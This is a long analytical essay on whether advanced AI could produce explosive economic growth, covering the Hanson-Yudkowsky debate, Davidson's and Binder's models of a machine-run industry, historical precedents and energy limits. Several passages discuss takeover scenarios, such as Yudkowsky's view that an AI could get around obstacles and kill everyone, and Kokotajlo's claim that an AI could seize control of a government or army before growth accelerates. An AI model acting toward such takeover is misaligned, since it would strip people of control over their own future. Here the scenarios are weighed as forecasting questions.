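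Bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy would also remain. An intelligence explosion that produced perfect office software but no capable robots might raise GDP by less than a fifth in total. To cause sustained explosive growth, AI research would have to produce machines that could also do most physical work, cheaply enough for firms to build them in large numbers.

GDP growth could also speed up without a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research. If growing supplies of chips, data and money kept AI improving at a steady rate, machines might eventually do most jobs at a low cost, and growth could then speed up across the whole economy.

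## Does the whole world economy grow as one system?

Growth models usually use one variable for output, which could be the output of a laboratory, a country or the whole world. The choice matters because a system can accelerate on its own only if it contains most of what it needs to grow.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later exchanges. Both men thought machines could bring far faster growth than today's, and they disagreed mainly about where it would happen. Hanson pictured an economy of software copies of human brains, in which total output might double every year or even every month. Yudkowsky pictured one AI project improving its own software until it was more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

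### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped make better tools, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history have substantially changed world growth.

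The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Engelbart had a head start of many years on one of the century's most powerful inventions, but the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

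He had made a similar point about the whole economy in Cato Unbound's *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions*, arguing that most valuable innovations are tiny changes to the millions of procedures people follow at work. People already think of more changes than they can try, but they lack a good way to pick out the promising ones and pass them to someone who can use them. A firm that cut itself off from the world would have to do all of this with its own staff.

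Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best of several competitors gets ahead. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It is smaller when firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers gain too, and when rivals can see and copy what the winner does. The gap was enormous early in the history of life, when one form of life apparently eliminated every other. It was much smaller for farming and industry, mainly because, Hanson argues, information leaked more easily.

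In a later summary quoted by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson says he thinks a local explosion would require a very powerful set of AI design ideas that nobody has found yet. One team would have to find these ideas first and keep them secret for long enough.

### Yudkowsky's case for local growth

Yudkowsky started from the premise that people still think with much the same brains as the first farmers, even though writing and science have improved what they know. An AI that could rewrite its own software would be different, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He thought Engelbart's team had failed to take off because its work didn't make it more productive quickly enough.

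Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that knowledge crosses borders, so the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the next, even if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. China's economy was then growing about 8% a year and Australia's about 3%, because China could easily adopt what richer countries had already worked out.

Yudkowsky uses evolution as the opposite case. Useful genetic changes in our ancestors never reached chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further and further behind. So whether a leader pulls away depends on whether its gains can spread. He sketches two extremes for AI.

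| | One project pulls ahead | Many projects advance together |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange them freely |
| Research | Mostly secret | Mostly published or sold |
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Main source of gains | The AI's changes to itself | The wider economy of machines |
| Late breakthroughs | Turn a lead of days into dominance | Arrive gradually, with rivals close behind |

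He leans towards the first column, mainly because he expects very high returns to self-improvement. In a deliberately absurd example, someone finds a trick that leads to superintelligence five seconds later, and no rival is likely to find it in that time. But he notes that open-source chess programs improved faster because their makers shared ideas. That and Hanson's arguments made him take the second column more seriously.

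AI today has features of both. Most leading language models use versions of the same basic design, and companies copy each other's methods. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers copied and improved on American training techniques. But only a few companies lead the field, and they keep much of their research secret.

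Even in the second column, the growing economy might be one of machines, and people might not share in the growth, because an AI could install another AI's improvements in a way that a human brain couldn't. Yudkowsky compares people in such a world to a country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Such a country can stay poor indefinitely while its neighbours get rich.

### What each side holds against the other

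Hanson mainly objected that Yudkowsky relied on a new, untested theory of what drives growth. As Hanson read it, the theory implied that writing and science, which improved how people think, should have brought the largest accelerations after the arrival of human culture. But writing can hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Hanson thought industry owed more to networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his argument.

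Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Hanson extended trends into conditions where they might not hold. Human engineers have kept chips improving at a steady rate, but if AI running on those chips took over the work, as in Solomonoff's model, chips should improve faster. Past economic growth rates have the same weakness, because they all come from economies run by human brains. He added that forecasters who rely on historical comparisons rarely choose the same one. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it to Moore's law, and an online critic compared it to failed prophecies of a new world.

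Hanson has much better evidence about how innovation has worked among people. Yudkowsky gives a good reason why that evidence might not apply to machines that redesign themselves, but his best example is the evolution of a single group of apes over millions of years.

### Vinding's two models

The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes a similar disagreement with two models. In the first, individual thinking ability is the main driver of progress and the main limit on it. Once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, they take over research, and the economy may double in months or weeks. In the second, thinking is one part of a network that also includes instruments, mines, power stations and factories, all of which help improve one another. Better machine thinking helps, but the rest of the network still limits growth, so progress continues roughly on trend.

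Vinding finds the network model more plausible. Human brains are no larger than they were 20,000 years ago and may be smaller, yet people can do vastly more. He credits this largely to accumulated tools and culture. Computers have far outperformed people at arithmetic since about 1950, and they do more of the work of science every year, but world growth has slowed since the 1960s. If thinking were the main limit on growth, he would expect growth to have risen. He also points out that energy use and world output have grown closely together, so explosive growth would probably require an explosion in energy production, which better software alone can't deliver.

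That last point is the hardest to reconcile with the individual-thinking model. An advanced AI might design a better power station in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to build it.

The network model doesn't account well for the difference between a calculator and a worker. A calculator multiplies better than any person but can't decide what to multiply. As long as people had to choose the problems, check the results and act on them, they could still limit growth however good calculators became. The effect of past computers on growth is therefore weak evidence about machines that could do those jobs too. Slower population growth also explains part of the slowdown he cites.

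Vinding also argues that some important technologies, such as electric motors, which are already around 90% efficient, have little room left to improve. But heat pumps are still far from their physical limit. They typically deliver about four units of heat for each unit of electricity, and the limit is about 30 when it is 10°C colder outside than inside.

Hanson agrees with the network model that no single machine is likely to get far ahead of the rest, but he still expects explosive growth because he thinks the whole network could speed up. So even if progress depends on many industries, it won't necessarily be slow.

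### Regions cut off after the last ice age

If ideas spread easily, places that share them should advance together, while isolated places should advance at different rates. Kremer tested this using regions that were separated when seas rose at the end of the last ice age and had almost no contact until Europeans began crossing the oceans. His model predicts that regions with more land, and so more people to have ideas, would have developed better technology by then. Because better technology led to larger populations rather than higher incomes, these regions should also have been more densely populated.

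| Region | Land, million square km | People around 1500 | People per square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.9 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

Ranking the regions by technology gives the same order as ranking them by size. Europe, Asia and Africa had iron tools and ocean-going ships. The Americas had farming and large cities but no ironworking. Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the last inhabitants died out a few thousand years after the sea cut them off.

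One objection is that four or five regions make a very small sample, and another is that they differed in much more than size. Most of Australia is dry, for example. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that Eurasia had far more wild plants and animals suitable for farming, and that crops spread easily across it because places at the same latitude have similar climates. Also, Tasmania's range of densities includes Australia's figure, so density can't rank the two.

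The American figure is also low compared with later estimates. Another geographer, William Denevan, estimated that about 54 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, which would raise the density to 1.4 people per square kilometre. That is still less than a third of the density for Europe, Asia and Africa, so the ranking doesn't change.

Small differences in growth can open gaps this large if nothing closes them. If the Americas and the connected continents had started with equal densities 10,000 years earlier, a difference of less than 0.03 percentage points a year would have produced the 13-fold gap in the table. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a leader pulls away when its gains can't spread. But the leader here was a network of three continents whose many rival states traded, fought and copied one another. That is closer to Hanson's picture of how innovation works.

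### Britain's lead and how it spread

Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of one country getting ahead. Davidson writes that its share of world output rose eightfold. Maddison's estimates show a rise that large only if it is measured from 1500 (about 1.1%) to 1870 (about 9%). From 1700 to 1870, the share roughly tripled. Between 1820 and 1870, British output grew about 2% a year, while world output grew about 0.9%. By 1913, Britain's share had fallen to about 8%.

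The next table uses Maddison's estimates to show British income per person as a multiple of income elsewhere.

| Compared with | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Germany | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| United States | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| India | 3.2 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| China | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.9 |

Britain never got far ahead of the richer of its competitors. Its lead over France and Germany was shrinking by the late nineteenth century, and America had overtaken it by 1913. India and China fell much further behind, and neither began to catch up quickly until late in the twentieth century. The 1820 figures for India and China are very rough, but only huge errors would reverse the pattern. Industrial growth was shared among a group of countries that could use the new methods, not across the whole world.

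Britain tried to keep its methods at home. It banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the design of the machines, sailed to America in 1789 and soon helped set up a mill in Rhode Island. Britain also depended on foreigners for materials and customers. Its most famous industry spun cotton, which couldn't grow in Britain, and sold much of the cloth abroad.

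Davidson suggests that AI could do for America what industry did for Britain and raise its share of world output from 25% to about 70%. An eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, from about 1 to 3 now to 8 to 3, would give America 73%. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took centuries and started from a tiny share, and other countries began to catch up when Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output.

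### Would world output show the change first?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of whether the change will be gradual. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year.

Hyperbolic growth passes this test unless the curve is so steep that each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. If each doubling takes half as long, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. With Roodman's exponent of 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long, and about five and a half years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the first one-year doubling.

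Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. The weaker version would be so useful that it would transform the economy first. If he is right, the builder of the stronger system would face rivals who already had very good AI, which would make it harder to get far ahead of them.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss this argument in detail in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*. Yudkowsky objects that a system can be nearly as advanced as another and still far less useful. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the design of the human brain but less than 10% of our effect on the world. He also argues that regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from noticeably raising GDP. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because testing and approval take most of the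 time. He expects world growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to get around such obstacles kills everyone.

Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will design AI to be useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution shows a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. This makes a sudden jump possible without making it likely, particularly if companies can earn money from each version along the way.

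The test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, not how widely it is shared. Hanson expects growth to be shared, but he also thinks the next transition could take less than 15 years and end with output doubling every week or two. A transition that fast might leave no time for a four-year doubling. One company could also pull far ahead of others after weaker AI had made the whole world richer.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks GDP is the wrong thing to watch because people could easily lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe before growth speeds up. Firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology, and growth can slow while they pay for the change. An AI, or a group using one, might need much less time to gain control of a government or an army.

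He uses European conquest as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and the Philippines, and controlled ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output had grown only about 0.3% a year since 1500, and the rapid growth of the industrial era was still more than a century away. So power can shift greatly before world output changes much, although much of the damage in the Americas came from European diseases, which killed most of the population.

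Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up first, because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than older technologies. Kokotajlo doesn't claim his argument is conclusive. He thinks the decisive point could come years before or years after growth accelerates, so he doesn't use one to predict the other. If he is right, steady GDP growth is poor evidence that no laboratory or country is getting ahead.

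### Buying, copying and replacing suppliers

Davidson's 2025 essay examines what a country would need to outgrow everyone else. Suppose one country produces 60% of world output and neither trades with nor copies from the rest of the world. If growth is hyperbolic, with each side's growth rate proportional to its output, the leader might start at 6% a year and the rest at 4%. The leader's share would rise to 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16.5. If both grew at the same exponential rate, the leader's share would stay at 60%.

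This works only for the larger side. If the country produced 25% of world output and all other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a larger system and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country, possibly together with its allies, would need more than half of world output to separate from the other economies without falling behind.

Copying is the obstacle he takes most seriously. The next table shows how much more a leader would produce than a rival who followed exactly the same path some time later.

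| Time behind | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 14 times | 1,024 times | Over 10^36 times |
| 1 year | 1.03 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| 1 month | 1.002 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times | 2 times |

Faster growth makes a fixed delay between leader and follower more important. If growth rose tenfold and the delay fell from ten years to one, the leader's economy would still be only about 1.3 times as large as the follower's. If the delay stayed at ten years, it would be 14 times as large.

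In an online discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how AI would change the delay in copying new technology. Kokotajlo argues that people would still take months or years to copy a new machine, and that a much faster leader would have moved on by then. He also expects fewer leaks once AI systems do the secret work instead of employees whom a rival could bribe or hire. Davidson replies that if AI makes designing new technology a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying by at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues than the original designer had.

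That reply assumes the follower has AI about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo imagines a leader six months ahead while AI is improving extraordinarily quickly, so the follower's AI is much worse. Davidson accepts that such a gap could make copying too slow. He adds that the follower would get equally good AI once software progress slowed, and might then catch up if building factories and robots took many more years. How long the follower is delayed therefore depends partly on whether the leader sells its best AI abroad.

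Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies could earn far more by selling their AI abroad, for example to run German factories, than by keeping it at home. The new robots would then be made in Germany, where the government could tax them and engineers could take them apart. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Kokotajlo replies that European colonial powers built factories, mines and railways on other continents without giving up control of them.

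A leader must also deal with suppliers it can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks ASML could demand a large share of the profits from AI, or wait six months and work with a rival. Kokotajlo thinks a company with vastly better AI could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to help build a replacement. If ASML does get a large share of the profits, some of the leader's gains go to the Netherlands and fund growth there.

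The faster the leader can grow, the less time it would lose by becoming self-sufficient. In Davidson's example, cutting off trade reduces output to a third of its previous level. At 3% annual growth, recovery would take 37 years. An economy that doubled every year would need 19 months, and one that doubled every month would need about seven weeks. Fast growth could therefore reduce a loss that would be ruinous today to a minor delay, but only if the leader could grow that fast without its former suppliers.

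A single firm would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion of it would need almost nine doublings to match the rest, even if the rest didn't grow. That would take less than nine months if the company's capital doubled every month. It would take nearly nine years at the one-year doubling time he expects soon after AI can do all human work. Rivals would probably catch up in software long before those nine years passed, unless machines could build more machines much faster than he expects.

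## Could a machine-run industry grow apart from the human economy?

An industry could keep doubling every year only if it made nearly everything it used. Robots need motors, metals and chips. Factories need steel and concrete, which come from mines, quarries and furnaces, and all of these need power stations. The AI that runs the robots needs data centres full of chips, which are made in some of the most complicated factories in the world. A machine-run industry that couldn't make one essential part could grow only as fast as it could buy that part.

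### Copying everything

The doubling time of a machine-run sector depends on how long it takes to produce a copy of everything it uses. A hypothetical town of machines that put its whole output into building one thing at a time might need one month to copy its robots and computers, three months for its factories and eight for its power stations, or 12 months in all. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the town builds faster as it grows and doubles in 8.3 months (12 × ln 2).

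The town's doubling time depends mostly on its power stations. If robots and computers took no work to make, the doubling time would fall from 8.3 months to 7.6. If power stations took half as much work to build, it would fall to 5.5 months. But if the materials for a power station sat idle for an average of a year during construction, the town would take 13 months to double, no matter how quickly it could make robots.

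Power is a slow component in real economies too. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, from a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how long each American industry's equipment would take to produce enough to replace itself if robots did all the work. Machine tools would take about a month and computing about ten days. Solar power would take 1.6 years, and that alone would keep a solar-powered economy from doubling in less than 13 months. With every other industry included, doubling would take 17 months. Oil, gas and coal would allow faster growth.

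### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, divides the expansion of a machine-run industry into three stages.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People, following instructions from AI | Tenfold output within a few years |
| Autonomous factories | Robots | Doubling about once a year |
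| Nanotechnology | Very small machines that build things atom by atom | Doubling in perhaps a week |

The tenfold rise in the first stage is hard to believe. At 1.7% growth a year, American output per person would take about 137 years to rise that much. Under the standard production function, AI would have to make labour 27 times as effective to raise output tenfold with the same buildings and machines.

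The weekly figure comes from Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast in which Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for it. Physics allows such speeds, since the fastest algae double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity or hold up a building. Nobody has built a tiny machine that can do these things and also copy itself.

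The yearly doubling in the second stage has the best support. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder reaches a similar figure from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out, then uses a method the mathematician John von Neumann developed in the 1930s to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

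Binder assumes that computing and robot bodies priced at $30,000 each replace workers. A robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. A $425,000 share of a data centre would replace more than a hundred workers. The table adds his assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free and factories keep their present hours | 14 months |
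| Robots and computing cost money | 15 months |
| Factories run at emergency rates | 11 months |
| Mining costs more and building takes time | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

These figures don't depend on any new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. They depend much more on how many hours factories run and how much people consume than on the price of robots. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories kept their present hours, the economy would still double in just over two years. But the computing figure is based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, which could be a hundred times too high or too low.

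A reader of the series objected that chips could hold back the whole economy, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by starting more factories early. Suppose a component makes up 1% of all equipment and takes three years to arrive. An economy that doubles every 14 months would be six times as large by then, so it would have to order six times as many units as it needs now. The component would slow growth as much as if it made up 6% of equipment, which is still a small share.

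This works only if chip-makers can expand sixfold by spending more. If only one supplier knows how to make an essential tool, more money may not help for years. Binder accepts that his tables could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry. His estimate is good evidence that ordinary heavy industry could copy itself quickly, but much weaker evidence about the few most specialised parts.

### Starting from today's economy

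A machine sector would have to begin with equipment from the human economy, though it might not need much. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* considers a sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of GDP each year. If the share is 13%, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, the sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years. If the share is 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Cutting the outside investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because seven doublings make up the difference.

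This is a strong argument that fast growth could begin locally. A company or a small country could afford the starting equipment, and for most of the twelve years world output would hardly change.

Binder's more detailed model is slower at first because America makes too few machine tools and too little metal for rapid expansion. In the version where factories keep their present hours and people's consumption stays at today's level, energy production reaches twice its present level after 4.3 years, four times after 6.2 years and eight times after 7.7 years, an average of 31% growth a year. In the version where factories run around the clock, the eightfold rise takes 4.9 years.

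These are the fastest paths a planner could choose if all the new capital started working immediately. If building takes half a year and half of output is saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, even with factories running around the clock, and the second takes another 2.3. Real investors would also need time to notice the opportunity and learn how to build automated factories.

During those years, the machine sector would still be tied to the human economy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Prices of physical goods would rise, so a family building a house would pay more for cement that a robot company also wanted. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories than before.

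### When automation pays for itself

Even a sector that could copy itself would need somebody to pay for the copies. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation stops depending on money that workers save from their wages. They call this point breakaway. An economy reaches it when

saving from capital income + saving from AI income ≥ investment needed to continue automating

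The investment has to replace worn-out machines and AI systems, maintain AI's ability to help people, and extend automation to more tasks. Here is an invented economy before and after a further round of automation. The owners of its machines and AI save 40% of their income.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 95 |
| Income from machines and buildings | 30 | 28.5 |
| Income from AI workers | 20 | 38 |
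| Wages | 50 | 28.5 |
| Owners' saving | 20 | 26.6 |
| Investment needed | 25 | 26 |

Before the change, automation falls short by 5, and workers must save a tenth of their wages to fill the gap. Afterwards, the owners' saving covers everything. Output falls, but AI's share of income rises by more than enough to compensate. So breakaway can happen even when further automation makes the economy less productive and people still do a good part of the work.

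Automation can also stall before it reaches breakaway if it cuts wages faster than it raises the owners' income, because workers then save less and the money for the next machines may run out. Staying in breakaway requires each further step to add at least as much to the owners' saving as to the cost of continuing. In the paper's simplest version, automating tasks at a constant pace costs 50 times as much when 1% of tasks remain as when half remain, though the cost would rise less if the pace needed to continue fell.

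Adding AI workers can raise or lower people's total wages, depending on how easily AI can replace people. If capital other than AI receives 30% of income, total wages rise when the elasticity of substitution between AI workers and people is below about 3.3 and fall when it is higher.

Edhan and Hellman's model is theoretical, and they don't estimate when an economy might reach breakaway. The model describes independence from workers' savings, not from people. The owners who save 40% may be people, who could decide to spend the money instead. A machine sector could have enough money to buy everything it needed and still depend on a company that refused to sell it a lithography machine. It could also have the technology to make everything it needed but lack the money to expand.

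### Land, ore, permits and customers

Binder thinks an autonomous sector would need nothing from the rest of the economy once it was large enough. But its mines, solar farms and factories would still take up land that somebody owns, and farms and cities need land too.

Costlier minerals would be a fairly small problem, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. If mining became three times as expensive, total costs would rise by about 2%. Copper comes closest to a serious shortage. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take about as much as has ever been mined, 800 million tonnes. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and would fall to about 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000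 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though it makes equipment somewhat bulkier.

Oil would run short sooner. With present methods, building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the known reserves. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

People also control the permits. Binder argues that no ban could last, because a factory refused by one American state would go to another, and a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't. This is a good reason to doubt that rules could stop machine industry forever, but it is less convincing about the first ten years. A permissive country would also need ore, chips and grid equipment, and it would have to buy some of these from countries that might refuse to sell.

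A lack of customers could also limit growth. One commenter on Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day in an economy that doubled every month. Another replied that factories could keep buying from one another, as they would on an empty planet. Their owners would still need a reason to keep building, such as an arms race or competition between companies, where an owner who reinvests everything soon overtakes one who reinvests half. Ordinary shoppers might also want far more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings.

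Binder calculates that if one task in 20 still needed people, and workers could move to those tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. All of this assumes that AI could do the rest of the work and that people would let it. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but offer very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, since he treats full automation as an assumption and calls it a question about technology, not economics.

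### More machines without more GDP

Binder forecasts physical output instead of GDP. The two could diverge widely because GDP values goods at the prices people pay for them. Suppose a company makes a million robots this year at $30,000 each and two million next year at $12,000. Its output doubles, but its sales fall from $30 billion to $24 billion. Statisticians correct for the fall in price, so they record the doubling, but they weight it by the company's share of spending, which has shrunk.

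A machine sector could therefore double every year without causing explosive growth as this reference defines it. If the rest of the world economy grew 3% a year, the machine sector would have to make up 28% of gross world product by value to bring total growth to 30%. It might reach that share if its owners kept spending heavily on new machines, because gross world product includes investment. If machines became so cheap that the sector made up only 5% of gross world product, total growth would be less than 8%, even with the sector doubling every year.

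GDP can also grow faster than physical output. An AI doctor or tutor uses electricity but hardly any steel, and a better medicine may weigh no more than the one it replaces. If services and designs like these made up 70% of spending and doubled in a year while the output of physical goods stayed the same, GDP would rise by 70%. In practice, users would get some of the gain for free, and official figures would miss that part.

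The better measure depends on the question. A country worried about its neighbour's army should count factories and drones, whatever they cost. Judging how well people live requires knowing what they can buy, and doubling the number of robots that build only robots adds nothing to that. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and far faster technological change, but growth rates orders of magnitude below those in the explosive forecasts. These predictions are compatible because technology can transform what people do without an equal rise in the value of what they buy.

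### How many doublings the planet allows

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that explosive growth in AI cannot cause explosive economic growth, because any gain in efficiency increases total energy use and the economy is fast approaching physical limits. The limits are real, but the argument depends on how close they are. The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, and we can estimate how many times that could double.

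Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The 20 TW they use now comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the Earth absorbs about 240 from the sun. If energy use rose a hundredfold, the extra heat would be about 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels on the ground would add much less, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. Nuclear power, or sunlight beamed down from space, would add the full amount.

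*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the growth of data centres, models how waste heat could warm Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. A simple version uses the rule that a warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Earth's average surface temperature would then reach boiling point when energy use was about 11,000 times today's, or after 13.4 doublings. The real climate would probably reach it sooner, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

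Sunlight sets similar limits. Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 TW. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times the energy people capture now, and the limit for solar power collected in space at a billion times the limit on Earth.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Years at 30% growth | Years at 3% growth |
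|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 | 18 | 156 |
| Solar panels on all land | 300 | 8.2 | 22 | 193 |
| Forethought's limit for solar on Earth | 3,000 | 11.6 | 31 | 271 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,700 | 13.1 | 35 | 307 |
| Solar power in space | 3 trillion | 41 | 110 | 972 |

The two estimates for solar power on Earth differ tenfold, but that is only a little over three doublings. Even today's growth can't continue forever on one planet. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* estimates that energy use, at its present growth rate, would exceed all incoming sunlight in about 400 years.

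Output could double more often than energy use if each unit of energy produced more. Services and computing have plenty of room to improve in this way, but heavy industry has less. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so perfect efficiency would allow only about one more doubling of output from the same energy.

None of the limits in the table would prevent a decade of explosive growth at 30% a year, which would make output 14 times as large (3.8 doublings). If output instead doubled every year, it would be 1,024 times as large after ten years, and even covering all land with solar panels wouldn't supply enough energy unless efficiency improved enormously. Yearly doubling on Earth could last perhaps eight years.

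How fast energy supplies can be built could matter before their total size does. A power source can't multiply faster than it replaces the energy used to make it. Binder designed a solar power system, on paper, with very thin panels that last only a year, and calculated that it could replace that energy in about ten days. With factories and building delays included, it could double in ten days to a month. The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also needs caesium and iodine, and present reserves of both would run out at around 100 TW, after two or three doublings of world energy use. Other designs might avoid caesium, and seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it costs more to extract.

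Over a decade, the more serious obstacles are retooling factories, expanding chip production, obtaining permits and replacing fossil fuels. An economy 14 times as large that ran on today's mix of fuels would emit 14 times as much carbon dioxide each year. Binder estimates that switching to solar and nuclear power at present costs would lengthen the doubling time of physical output from about one year to nearly two, so output would still grow by more than 40% a year.

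## Is AI raising economy-wide growth yet, and how quickly could it do so?

National statistics should show signs of an AI-driven acceleration well before growth reaches 30% a year. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, set out six signs to look for. He uses "singularity" for the point at which improvements in computing and AI push growth above 20% a year. He had circulated the paper since 2015, so his data come mostly from before modern AI, but anyone can repeat the tests on newer figures.

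### Nordhaus's six tests

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, which means computers and software. Growth depends on s, capital's share of income:

growth of output = s × (improvement in machines + growth in their number) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

If labour is constant and machines improve by 10% a year while their number grows by 5%, output grows 4.5% a year when capital's share of income is 30% and 12% when it is 80%. When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100% as machines improve, so growth accelerates even if machines keep improving at the same rate. In Nordhaus's example, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. Wages explode too, because total income grows much faster than the workers' share of it shrinks.

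| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Most estimates are below 1 |
| Productivity growth rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s | TFP growth fell to 0.8% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes | Still rising |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio was slowly falling | Economists dispute the direction |
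| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes | Still rising |
| Large productivity gains missing from official figures | No | No regular estimates |

The data fit two of the tests, but the changes were slow. Capital's share of income had risen by a little under half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%, which would happen around 2100 at that pace. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as wrong.

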